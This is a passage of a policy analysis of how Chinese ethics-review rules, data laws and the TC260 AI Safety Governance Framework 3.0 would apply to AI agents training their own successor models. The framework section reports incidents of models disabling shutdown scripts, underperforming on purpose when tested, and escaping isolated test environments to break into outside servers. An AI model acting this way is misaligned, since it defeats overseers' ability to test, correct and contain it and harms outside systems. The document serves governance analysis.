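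Article 24 could have more effect. It provides for a national security review of data processing that may affect national security, and the result is final. In principle, officials could use this power to examine a major training run before any release. But they would have to treat the run as data processing, and using AI agents to do the research does not by itself require a developer to ask for a review.

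The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, applies when training data includes information about identifiable people. The developer needs their consent or another legal basis, such as reasonable use of information those people have already made public. Scientific research is not a separate basis. Legal 500 reports that the Beijing Internet Court has applied the definition of personal information to facial information in AI face-swapping apps.

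This law also has rules on "automated decision-making", which it defines narrowly as using programs to assess a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and then make decisions. An agent that chooses how to train a model does not fit that definition. A developer could also avoid most of the law by training on code, mathematics and synthetic data that contain no personal information. Such data may be enough for a model used mainly for AI research.

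### The company, released and state-laboratory runs

The table shows when each instrument would apply to the three civilian test runs.

| Instrument | Company run | Released run | State-laboratory run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and deep synthesis provisions | Not at all | From launch | Only if the laboratory supports an online service |
| Labelling measures | Not at all | From launch | Not at all |
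| Companion measures | Only the limit on training with users' conversations, if the company runs a companion service | From launch, if the product is a companion | Not at all |
| Opinions on AI agents | As guidance | As guidance | As guidance |
| Cybersecurity and Data Security Laws | From the start | From the start | From the start |
| Personal Information Protection Law | If the data includes personal information | If the data includes personal information | If the data includes personal information |

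If an inspector visited the company in the middle of its run, the general laws would allow questions about who was responsible for network security, whether the logs went back six months and where any personal information came from. A bad answer could lead to a fine or an order to fix the problem. If the answers were good, the company would not have to disclose how much of the work its agents did without supervision, or how much better the new model was at AI research.

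In the released run, later successors can trigger further checks after launch. A companion provider, for example, must carry out a new security assessment when new technology significantly changes its service, so replacing the model with its successor could require one. The assessment would cover matters such as training data, user protection and emergency response, but the measures do not require the provider to explain how the old model built the new one.

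Being public does not give the state laboratory a general exemption from the data laws. The Personal Information Protection Law expressly covers state organs, and a civilian institute cannot rely on the separate rules for military data and networks. If the laboratory gave its successor model to a company for use in a public app, it could become a technical supporter under the deep synthesis provisions. It would then have to keep its training data secure and review its algorithms, but it could still use the same model privately to train the next one.

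## Ethics review of AI research

Under trial measures issued in 2023 and 2026, a developer in China must obtain ethics approval before it starts AI research that may pose ethical risks, even if it will never release the result. This requirement is the main exception to the pattern in which unreleased AI work is unregulated. It applies to the research itself, whereas China's rules on online services apply once a developer has users, and its general data laws apply to networks and records.

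The 2023 measures cover every field of science and took effect on 1 December of that year, according to the translation in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The Ministry of Science and Technology issued them with nine other bodies, including the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission. According to the ministry's notice, the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body, had agreed to them.

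The 2026 measures adapt this system to AI, and the older measures apply to anything the new ones don't cover. MIIT and nine other agencies announced the new measures on 3 April. They impose duties on developers and refer to penalties in other laws, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "guideline" in English. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation of the full text.

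### Which research needs review

Article 2 of the 2026 measures, in Geopolitechs' translation, covers AI research and development in mainland China if the work could raise ethical problems for people's dignity, lives or health, for public order, or for the environment and sustainable development. Unlike the Generative AI Measures, it applies even if the developer offers no service to the public, and it does not exempt in-house work. It would not cover training that a Chinese company does abroad.

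This scope is vague. The 2023 measures define an ethical risk as one "identified from an ethical perspective" in scientific work, which is nearly circular. In practice, the developer decides whether a project is covered. Researchers assess their own project using methods that their organization's ethics committee has written, and the project leader applies for review if the assessment finds that the project is covered. If it finds no ethical risk, the leader files nothing, and officials do not check that conclusion.

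### Committees and applications

Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own projects. Article 9 of the 2026 measures refers back to the 2023 measures, which require an AI organization to have an ethics committee only if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. Geopolitechs interprets the 2026 measures more broadly, as requiring a committee at every organization that develops AI. A developer without a suitable committee must commission a review from a service centre, which ministries or local authorities can set up within an existing organization.

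A committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in ethics and law, and people from outside the organization. At least five must attend an ordinary review meeting. Decisions require the agreement of at least two-thirds of those present, according to CSET's translation of the 2023 measures.

The application must describe the project's goals and plan, its staff and funding, the algorithms it will use, its data sources and how the developer will test the result. It must also name the expected products and their users. The project leader adds an assessment of the ethical risks, plans for monitoring and emergencies, and a written commitment to follow the rules.

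Neither the service rules nor the data laws require a developer to document this much before training starts. But the form would be hard to fill in for automated successor training. If AI agents will choose the data and design the algorithms, the project leader cannot describe either in advance. The leader could describe the limits on the agents' choices, such as the permitted data sources and the computing budget. The measures leave the committee to decide whether that is enough.

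### Decisions and follow-up

A committee normally has 30 days after accepting an application to decide, and can take longer over complex cases. It can approve the project, return it for revision and another review, or refuse it, according to MIIT's explanation of the measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026). An applicant has three working days to appeal. Under the 2023 measures, it is a violation to start a project without a required approval or to go beyond what the committee approved.

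The committee must check on approved work, generally at least every 12 months, and may suspend or terminate it. This power is stronger than any in the Generative AI Measures, which let officials suspend a public service but not a private training run.

However, a developer could train several successors in the twelve months between checks. The project leader must promptly report any change in ethical risk, but that helps only if the people in charge notice the change, and they may not closely follow the agents' work on a successor.

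Another difficulty is that a simplified procedure lets two committee members approve minor modifications to a plan the committee has already approved, provided the balance of risks and benefits does not get worse. A developer might present each successor model as a minor modification of the same plan, though that would be hard to defend if the new model were much better at AI research than the last one. If either member has doubts, or the two disagree, the case goes to a full meeting, so the developer could use the simplified procedure only if both members accepted its description.

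### The review criteria

Article 15 of the 2026 measures groups the review criteria under human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency, accountability, and privacy. Controllability is the most relevant to training successor models, and it requires reviewers to consider whether a model can cope with open environments and extreme situations, whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies.

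In a successor run, the users are the developer's own staff. They set the budget and can stop the work, so a committee could reasonably conclude that they control the system's basic operation, even if none of them knows why the agents preferred one model design to another. A stricter committee could decide that people who do not understand a system's choices cannot guide it. The measures are worded loosely enough to support either position, and they set no minimum level of human involvement.

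The accountability criterion may be more demanding. It covers whether logs and similar records hold enough information about data, algorithms, models and systems to trace the work at every stage, which goes beyond the network logs that the Cybersecurity Law requires. Agents can easily log everything they do, but a committee may learn very little from a complete record of thousands of automated experiments unless someone has the time and skill to interpret it.

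Reviewers must also judge whether a project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks. A committee worried about successor training could refuse approval on this ground alone. Fairness would matter less for a model that only the developer's engineers use, and so would privacy, unless the training data described real people.

Chinese experts have criticized such criteria for lacking detail. At the founding conference of China's national society for science and technology ethics in November 2026, the public policy scholar Jiang Xiaojuan said that ethical principles are hard to apply because they lack concrete yardsticks. Jiang added that technology is changing faster than the rules, according to Science and Technology Daily. Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics in the industrial and information technology sector, wants measurable technical indicators,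 according to *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026).

*从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (刘, 2026) describes August 2026 guidance on AI for medical imaging that is more detailed than the 2026 measures. Under the guidance, researchers should check that an algorithm's results hold up across different devices, hospitals and groups of patients, and should be cautious about training on synthetic data. The 2026 measures contain no comparable tests for an AI system that designs other AI systems.

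### The second review

Some projects need a second review by experts whom the government convenes. MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep the re-examination list, which has three entries:

- human-machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems that can mobilize public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous automated decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health

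All three come from the 2023 measures, whose longer list also covered research on new species, human stem cells in animal embryos, human germ cells and brain implants. The ministries can change the list at any time, but the separate list they issued for AI in 2026 contained nothing new.

After a developer's own committee approves a listed project, the developer applies for the second review. State-owned enterprises under the central government and institutes directly under central bodies apply to the relevant ministry, while other developers apply to provincial authorities. A panel of at least five experts then has 30 days to respond. The panel cannot include members of the committee that approved the project, and two-thirds of all its experts must agree on an opinion.

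The panel checks whether the committee's opinion followed the rules and assessed the risks reasonably. It works from that opinion and the original application, and can call in researchers to explain points. The committee makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion and must then check on the project at least every six months.

The list also determines what developers must report to the government. Within 30 days of approval, a developer must enter a listed project in a national database, with its plan and the results of both reviews, and then report on its progress every year. For unlisted research, the developer registers only its ethics committee and submits an annual report on the committee's work. Officials could therefore not know about a particular successor run unless it falls under one of the list's three entries.

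### Does successor training fall within the general scope?

Neither set of measures mentions AI that trains its successors, so whether such a project needs review depends on their general wording. A project needs review if it *may* pose a relevant risk, and loss of control over a powerful system could plainly endanger public order or human life. Chinese institutions already treat control as an ethical matter. The China Electronic Information Industry Development Research Institute, under MIIT, listed loss of control among five ethical risks of AI in its *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025). When Xinhua reported on the new ethics society, it named problems of managing and controlling AI alongside gene-edited babies. In *防风险，AI要有伦理边界*, an article in an official magazine, 王 (2026) argues that the more autonomous AI becomes, the more carefully people should treat its ethical risks.

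A company that wanted to avoid review could cite the harms that officials mention most. In its explanation, MIIT names algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes, which both affect people outside the developer. A model that only engineers use to write training code seems unlikely to cause either. The company could add that nearly all AI research aims at better models, so if the prospect of a more capable model were enough to require review, committees would have to examine most of the industry's work.

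The argument for inclusion is stronger, at least for training with little human direction. Coverage under Article 2 depends on what the research may lead to, not on who will use the model first, and the measures make controllability one of the main subjects of review. The simplified procedure also partly answers the objection about workload, since two committee members can review projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. But a company that took the narrower view could choose not to apply for review and would face no immediate check.

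### Does it appear on the re-examination list?

The entry on highly autonomous decision-making systems is the closest match, because the agents in a successor run make a long series of decisions with little supervision. The Chinese wording in MIIT's explanation is broader than some translations. Its word for safety, *anquan*, can also mean security, and an "etc." follows the named risks, so the settings need not involve hospitals or moving vehicles. If an uncontrolled successor could harm people or break into networks, a laboratory that builds one is arguably a setting with safety risks.

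The entry's wording gives good reason to doubt this. It covers systems developed *for* risky settings, which most naturally means the settings where people will use the finished system. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* describes these as systems "deployed in safety-critical scenarios", and Zhu describes them in almost the same way. A driving system easily fits that description, but a research model running on a company's own cluster makes decisions about experiments, and those decisions do not endanger anyone directly. The danger comes from what later models might do, and the entry does not mention such indirect risks.

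Under the present wording, a developer could probably treat successor training as unlisted. An official who wanted to demand a second review would still have a respectable argument. SESEC notes that the list's three categories are broad and trigger extra procedure rather than formally classify risk, which leaves officials some discretion.

The entry on public opinion could also apply to internal research, though less obviously. The service rules use a similar phrase for services that reach an audience, but the re-examination list applies it to the *development* of models that can mobilize opinion. Any leading language model can write persuasive political text, even if the public has no access to the model. Read literally, the entry would cover a successor model with strong general language skills even if its developer planned to use it only for research.

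That reading probably goes further than the drafters intended, since a model kept private has no audience to mobilize. It also would not cover a successor trained narrowly on code and mathematics. Still, under that reading, successor training could end up on the list because of an ability that has little to do with the risks of automated research.

### Weak points

The ethics committee belongs to the developer, which chooses its members and pays its costs. Geopolitechs compares this oversight to the regulation of pharmaceuticals and medical research. The comparison with medical research is fair, since hospitals also run their own ethics boards, but the one with pharmaceuticals is less convincing because a drug company cannot approve its own drug.

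Self-review has practical advantages. Committee members understand the work, trade secrets stay inside the company, and the state does not need thousands of reviewers. The measures also require developers to let committees work independently, and the 2023 measures exclude members with a conflict of interest. But these safeguards would be hardest to maintain in a successor run that the company's competitive position depends on. The rules require some outside members but do not set a number, and the company itself is responsible for the first investigation of any violation. Employees or outsiders can complain to the authorities, but outsiders would first have to know the run existed.

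Service centres could be more independent. The 2026 measures bar a centre from conducting both reviews of the same project, so it cannot check its own work. But a company whose committee meets the requirements does not have to use a centre.

Article 26 weakens the second review. Developers may skip it if the activity already needs registration, filing or approval under rules such as those on generative AI, and if those procedures cover ethical requirements. MIIT says this exemption reduces companies' compliance burden. Geopolitechs reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, which would help them qualify for the exemption.

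The second review comes before development starts, however, while the filing with the internet regulator concerns a service that is about to reach the public or has just done so. A company that relied on the filing would replace an outside check before training with one after it. Also, a developer that keeps its model private has nothing to file, so it cannot use the waiver in Article 26. If the public opinion entry did cover private language models, they would need a second review that many public chatbots could avoid.

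Under Article 35, special rules for a particular industry prevail over the general ones if they are "consistent with the spirit of these Measures". This lets health or finance regulators write procedures that suit their fields. It could also let a ministry adopt a lighter procedure for research it wants to promote, because no one has to show that a sector's rules are at least as strict as the general ones.

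The measures create no penalties of their own, as SESEC confirms. For penalties, Article 32 refers to the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and to the three general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A company that skipped ethics review but kept its network secure and handled its data lawfully would not have broken the duties that normally lead to fines under the three general laws. Officials would have to rely mainly on the science law, under which the agencies made the measures.

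The 2023 measures require the body that manages a state-funded research project to organize the investigation and punishment of violations. A private company that funds its own research has no outside funder with this duty.

### Changes from the 2025 draft

MIIT published a draft for comment on 7 August 2025. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) is a translation of that draft. The table compares the draft with the final text. Some small differences may come from translation, since different people translated the two versions.

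| Subject | August 2025 draft | Final 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | Organizations with "the necessary prerequisites" must form one | Organizations must form one as the 2023 measures require |
| Service centres | No bar on carrying out both reviews of a project | May not carry out both reviews of the same project |
| Data in the application | Types, sources, and methods of collection and cleaning | Sources and methods of collection |
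| Risks in the application | Risks from intended use, misuse and abuse | Risks from expected use, with measures for monitoring and early warning |
| Review criteria | No separate criterion for privacy | Privacy added |
| Laws named for penalties | Law on Scientific and Technological Progress | The same law and the three laws on networks and data |
| Re-examination list | Three activities | The same three activities |

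The changes to committees and service centres made the system stricter. Under the draft, an organization could argue that it lacked the means to set up a committee. Organizations working in sensitive areas can no longer argue this under the final text, which also names more laws under which officials can act.

The changes to the application, by contrast, reduce what developers must cover. The draft would have required them to describe data cleaning, one of the jobs that agents would do in a successor run. The final text drops that requirement and the express reference to misuse and abuse. Without that reference, a developer that expects to use a successor only for its own research has less reason to consider what would happen if someone stole the model or an employee gave it a harmful task. Reviewers can still raise these possibilities when they weigh the project's risks.

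The list did not change during eight months of consultation and drafting. It has no entry on AI research agents or self-improvement, although both the draft and the final text let the ministries add one later.

### The city pilots

MIIT began testing the system soon after it announced the measures. A notice of 9 May 2026 set up pilots from 1 June to 30 November in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) reports that the pilots require companies and research institutions to review their AI activities.

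SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* reports that each province was to nominate one or two cities, which would set up committees and service centres, try out the review procedures, and build a network for sharing information about risks. Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects during the six-month pilot. MIIT wanted the pilots to produce more than five standards and a database of cases, and it planned to check progress monthly. Cities that did well could expect publicity, funding and favourable policies.

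The expert reviews matter most for successor training because MIIT intended to use their findings when updating the re-examination list. But three reviews per province is a small sample, and the programme did not require any of them to involve automated AI research. Xinhua named algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the risks behind the pilots. The rewards for good performance might also encourage cities to report smooth procedures more readily than refused projects.

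The government has published little about how the pilots went. At a press conference on 26 August, vice minister Xin Guobin confirmed that MIIT was organizing several cities to carry out ethics reviews and services (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). Xin named no cities and gave no results. The cities were due to send MIIT summary reports after the pilots ended on 30 November, but no findings had been made public by early December. It is also unclear whether any committee has used its power to stop an AI project.

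Practice seems to be developing fastest in medicine. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, forum organizers presented a new version of Yijian, an AI agent that helps with ethics reviews. CCTV News reported that Yijian could now assess AI projects, with a focus on medical applications. Such an agent might help a committee read the long logs from a successor run, but the committee would then be relying on one automated system to check another.

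### The company, released and state-laboratory runs

In the company run, the project leader should apply to the company's ethics committee before the agents start work. The committee could demand better logs, require staff to approve each new round of training, or refuse permission. It could also accept that a spending cap and the power to stop the run provide enough control. Unless officials interpreted the re-examination list broadly, the company would not need a second review or have to register the project. The whole review could take place inside the company, and if the company's first assessment found no ethical risk, no review would take place.

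The company needs the same approval for a model it plans to release, and must get it before training rather than before launch. The application must name the expected products and users, so a company that already plans a public chatbot must tell the committee. The model would then fit the public opinion entry much more clearly, and the company would need a second review unless Article 26 exempted it. If the company decided only after training to release the model, the project leader would have to report the change to the committee where it affected the ethical risks.

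A state laboratory has the same duties as a company, but the state has more ways to enforce them. The laboratory's funder can investigate violations, and a laboratory directly under a central body would apply to a ministry for any second review. State institutes appear to be informing their staff about the rules. For example, the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reprinted the 2026 measures in its May 2026 staff bulletin, next to notices on party discipline. But the laboratory's own committee would still make the first decision. For work involving state secrets, the 2023 measures add only that everyone should handle it properly and lawfully.

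## The 2026 safety framework and its warning about self-improving AI

TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. It is the official Chinese document that deals most directly with self-improving AI, but it is non-binding guidance. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. The rules on public services and the ethics review measures, which do bind developers, contain no such statement.

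According to Xinhua, TC260 wrote the framework with help from the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own centre for data and technology support, along with research institutes and companies. It therefore gives a fair picture of how the regulator's experts see the risks. But the framework ranks below even a recommended standard, so developers can ignore it without breaking the law.

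### Loss of control in the three versions

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles the Chinese government had issued a year earlier. The framework treated loss of control as a distant possibility. It did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

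Version 2.0, released in September 2025, kept this scenario and added that it might begin with a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It did not specify the cause of the leap, which could be a discovery by human researchers as easily as AI improving itself. Version 2.0 also added a principle on preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said this was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

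The second version also covered remedies in more detail. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe an appendix that calls for human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the drafters suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". Such a switch would help if the agents in a successor run did something visibly wrong, but less so if the run appeared to be going well, because staff would see no reason to use it.

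Framework 3.0, the third version, lists models that break rules to finish a task, acquire permissions and resources without authorization, deceive evaluators or hide their abilities. By then the drafters had real incidents to describe, and a text box cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. In another case, models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into outside systems to improve their scores.

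That last case closely resembles a July 2026 incident discussed in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. OpenAI was testing how well its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one could exploit security flaws. It had relaxed their safety restrictions for the test but had barred them from direct internet access. The models got online anyway and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in search of material about the test. Chinese models can do similar things. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a British government testing sandbox in August.

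The OpenAI incident shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. China's ban on network intrusion would apply to such a case only once the model had reached someone else's servers.

### The passage on recursive self-improvement

In its preface, Framework 3.0 first describes agents, automated cyberattacks and risks that spread from networks into the physical world. It then says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models and algorithms learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. It adds that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this change will exceed human foresight and control.

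The 2026 framework describes the trend as already under way, a large change from the 2024 version, which discussed what future AI might do. But it cites no evidence for the trend and does not define it. The sentence could mean that AI systems fully train their successors or, more ordinarily, that models write much of the code engineers use to build the next model. The second reading fits the public evidence better. *当AI开始自己造自己*, a July 2026 commentary in the Chinese newspaper The Economic Observer, judged that the known cases amounted only to partial self-improvement.

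The framework calls for "attention and vigilance", but neither its preface nor the five principles that follow propose an approval procedure for self-improvement research, a limit on its scale or a duty to report it.

The fifth principle comes closest, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The wording does not depend on whether a model has been released, so it applies as much to a model inside a laboratory as to a public chatbot. But the principle, like the controllability criterion in ethics review, does not say how much human involvement counts as control.

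The drafters also call promoting AI innovation the first priority. Their first principle favours tolerance toward research, with regulatory "sandboxes" that leave developers room to make and correct mistakes, but it also calls for timely measures against risks to the public, national security and human survival. Elsewhere the drafters call for research into common norms on catastrophic AI risks, which suggests they do not think adequate norms exist yet.

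### What the framework asks of developers

The framework's fifth chapter has separate guidelines for developing models, deploying applications, running them and using them. Section 5.1, on the research and development of models and algorithms, covers the stage at which successor models are trained. Like the rest of the framework, it is advisory, so developers don't need approval under it to start a training run.

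A CCTV report, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), describes a general expectation that companies build safety into design, development, launch, operation and retirement. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV that the approach combines self-assessment by companies, checks by third parties and spot checks by regulators. The filing for a public model gives regulators an obvious occasion for a spot check, but an internal run gives them none, so in practice the company would probably assess itself. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

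Several of the risks in the framework are relevant to a team planning a successor run. On the misuse of synthetic data, the framework warns that models can lose rare information, accumulate errors and eventually get worse if developers repeatedly mix unscreened AI-generated data into their training sets. Other risks include agents with excessive permissions, the hijacking of training jobs and the theft of model weights. A team could screen its data, restrict what agents can access and protect the cluster. These measures would prevent familiar failures but do little about the concern in the preface that a run might work so well that people lose track of where it is heading.

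The framework calls for safety measures that match the level of risk, which it would grade by a system's setting of use, level of intelligence and scale of use. Unlike the recommendation provisions, it would take a system's capability into account, but an internal model would still score low on scale of use.

The Economic Observer commentary shows what firmer limits could look like. It sorts self-improvement into five tiers and proposes stricter conditions for each.

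| Tier | What the AI does | Proposed condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with ordinary research | No additional limits |
| 2 | Optimizes automatically toward a fixed goal | Isolated operation and logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limits on resources and permissions, compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audit |
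| 5 | Completes the full cycle of self-improvement | No unsupervised development in principle; experiments only with the highest safeguards and joint international evaluation |

The commentary also proposes that no single system should both make a change and evaluate it, and that people should approve every major change. Under this scheme, all four test runs would fall into at least the fourth tier, because agents do most of the research. Each would need a licence whether or not the developer planned a release. A regulator would find it hard to tell the third tier from the fourth, because it would need to know what share of the research the agents did, and the developer would hold nearly all the evidence.

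### How guidance gains force

Guidance can still affect what companies do. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV that the framework is not mandatory but is a benchmark regulators may follow when they oversee AI products and related business, according to English excerpts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the fuller Chinese text, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares it to a ruler. A company that expects officials to measure it against the framework has a reason to comply in advance. Wen adds that companies that follow the guidance will earn more trust from users.

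Both incentives matter for a company with a public product but are weak for the internal company run. A developer with no outside users has no user trust to gain, and officials cannot assess an unreported project against the framework. The state laboratory needs customers' trust even less, although its supervising ministry could ask it to follow the framework.

TC260 has followed guidance with a national standard before. In February 2024 it published security requirements for generative AI services as a technical document. Jia Kai, a scholar of public policy at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, noted that the document was not compulsory and that its effect would depend on how regulators, developers and outside assessors used it. Even so, Jia considered it the first time a national body had set out the substance of a safety assessment for AI algorithms. The national standard that companies now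 use to prepare their filings covers the same subject and took effect in November 2025. A companion standard, GB/T 45652—2025, took effect the same day and concerns development more directly, setting requirements for how developers collect, process and use pre-training and fine-tuning data.

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into standards and regulation much faster than the United States has with its own voluntary guidance. TC260 published a draft plan of the necessary standards four months after version 1.0. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks, and a draft standard for grading the security of AI applications followed in July 2026. The sentence on recursive improvement would be harder to turn into a standard, because a standard needs something to measure, such as the share of research decisions that agents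 make or the gain in research ability from one model to the next, and the preface offers neither.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of the framework was aimed mainly at a domestic audience. They pointed to the framework's record of producing Chinese standards, and to its release at cybersecurity week instead of the United Nations meetings later that month. TC260 released version 3.0 at the same domestic event, so their argument still holds. Each version also came with an English translation, and Chinese diplomats can cite the framework abroad as proof that China takes safety seriously. Sheehan and Singer also judged that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in both what officials say and what they do.

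### Voluntary commitments by developers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about risks. The commitments cover AI development in general and set no special conditions for AI that does AI research.

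The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is more specific. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published it in July 2025. It uses "red lines" for outcomes that developers should never accept and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The accompanying evaluation report treats uncontrolled autonomous AI research and development as a separate risk, alongside self-replication and strategic deception. A developer could apply these thresholds to a model it never meant to release, but adoption is voluntary, and no outside body can make a developer stop at a red line.

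Company practice is still developing. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026) says that safety testing is becoming harder, that traditional management methods fit AI poorly and that the industry urgently needs a systematic framework for action. The academy is a research institute under MIIT, so this is close to an official assessment. Outside scrutiny remains mostly optional. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments, but China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea that Anthropic supports.

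### Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay

The principle on human control has Xi Jinping's backing. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and Framework 3.0 used almost the same words two months later. A ministry could cite the speech to support regulating internal AI research, or to support only better monitoring of public services.

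MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) treats the speech as part of a longer record. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its memo quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, who said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in 2025 against reckless competition between countries. The quotations show a consistent official interest in control and international rules, but MIRI selected them to show that an agreement is possible, and none commits China to restricting any type of research at home. The most concrete item in the memo, a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons,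 concerns how armed forces use AI.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than the leadership. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed superintelligence with a *People's Daily* commentator in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). The interview ends with the argument that it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety than to risk an irreversible outcome. State media print attacks on the case for slowing down as well as the case itself. In September the *Global Times*, a party newspaper, called Anthropic's appeal for a slower pace a Cold War tactic.

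The strongest statement so far appeared in the print edition of *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published under the byline Qing Yuan, describes advanced agents that already show signs of continuous self-evolution, with abilities that traditional evaluations cannot easily predict. It adds that frontier models show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival.

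Readers disagree about how much this signals. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve AI improving itself, but the essay's earlier remark about self-evolving agents supports the stronger translation. *Qiushi*'s website then repeated the survival warning on 27 November, so the editors evidently did not regard it as a mistake.

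The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. The survival risk takes up one sentence, in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. The solutions, which the website reprinted separately, include safety red lines, better monitoring and human control, but also room for industry to experiment and respect for each country's choice of regulatory model. The essay proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It contains no request for Chinese developers to slow down or report their internal research. The *Qiushi* website's July commentary similarly urged leading AI companies to be prudent but opposed refusing to develop AI. On this evidence, party writers can now discuss self-improving AI as a serious danger, but the party has not decided to restrict it.

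Diplomacy has added little detail. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's short record of the meeting adds little.

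## Military research and military-civil fusion

China's civilian regulators have little authority over research inside the armed forces. The Central Military Commission writes the regulations for military institutes, and the main civilian laws on networks and data leave the regulation of military systems to it. No known published military rule restricts AI that trains its successors. Companies and universities that work for the military are harder to classify because they remain under civilian law for most purposes.

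### Military exceptions in the civilian laws

Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, leaves the Central Military Commission to "separately regulate the security protection of military networks". This was Article 78 until the amended law took effect in January 2026, so older commentary cites that number. The article sets no minimum standard or deadline, and it does not require the commission to publish its rules.

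The Data Security Law has a similar provision in Article 54. According to the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, the Central Military Commission makes the measures for military data "in accordance with this Law". This requires the measures to follow the law's general principles, while the Cybersecurity Law has no such requirement. But this is a weak constraint, because the commission's own legislative bureau checks military rules.

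Both articles concern security, meaning protection against theft, intrusion and loss. Neither requires the commission to limit what military researchers build. Even complete and strict military data rules could therefore leave successor training unregulated, as the civilian data laws do.

The exceptions probably cover most of what a training run uses. The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*. Training examples, code, model weights and the agents' logs would all qualify, and would become military data when a military institute holds them. The Cybersecurity Law defines "network" and "network operator" but not "military network", so it is unclear whether a university cluster that runs military jobs two days a week counts as one.

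Separate provisions cover state secrets. Under Article 78 of the Cybersecurity Law, the operator of a network that holds state secrets must follow the secrecy rules in addition to the ordinary ones. Article 53 of the Data Security Law applies the secrecy law to any processing of secret data. A civilian university that takes on classified work must therefore follow the secrecy rules as well as the civilian ones, whereas a military institute on its own network is outside the civilian rules.

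### Four kinds of participant

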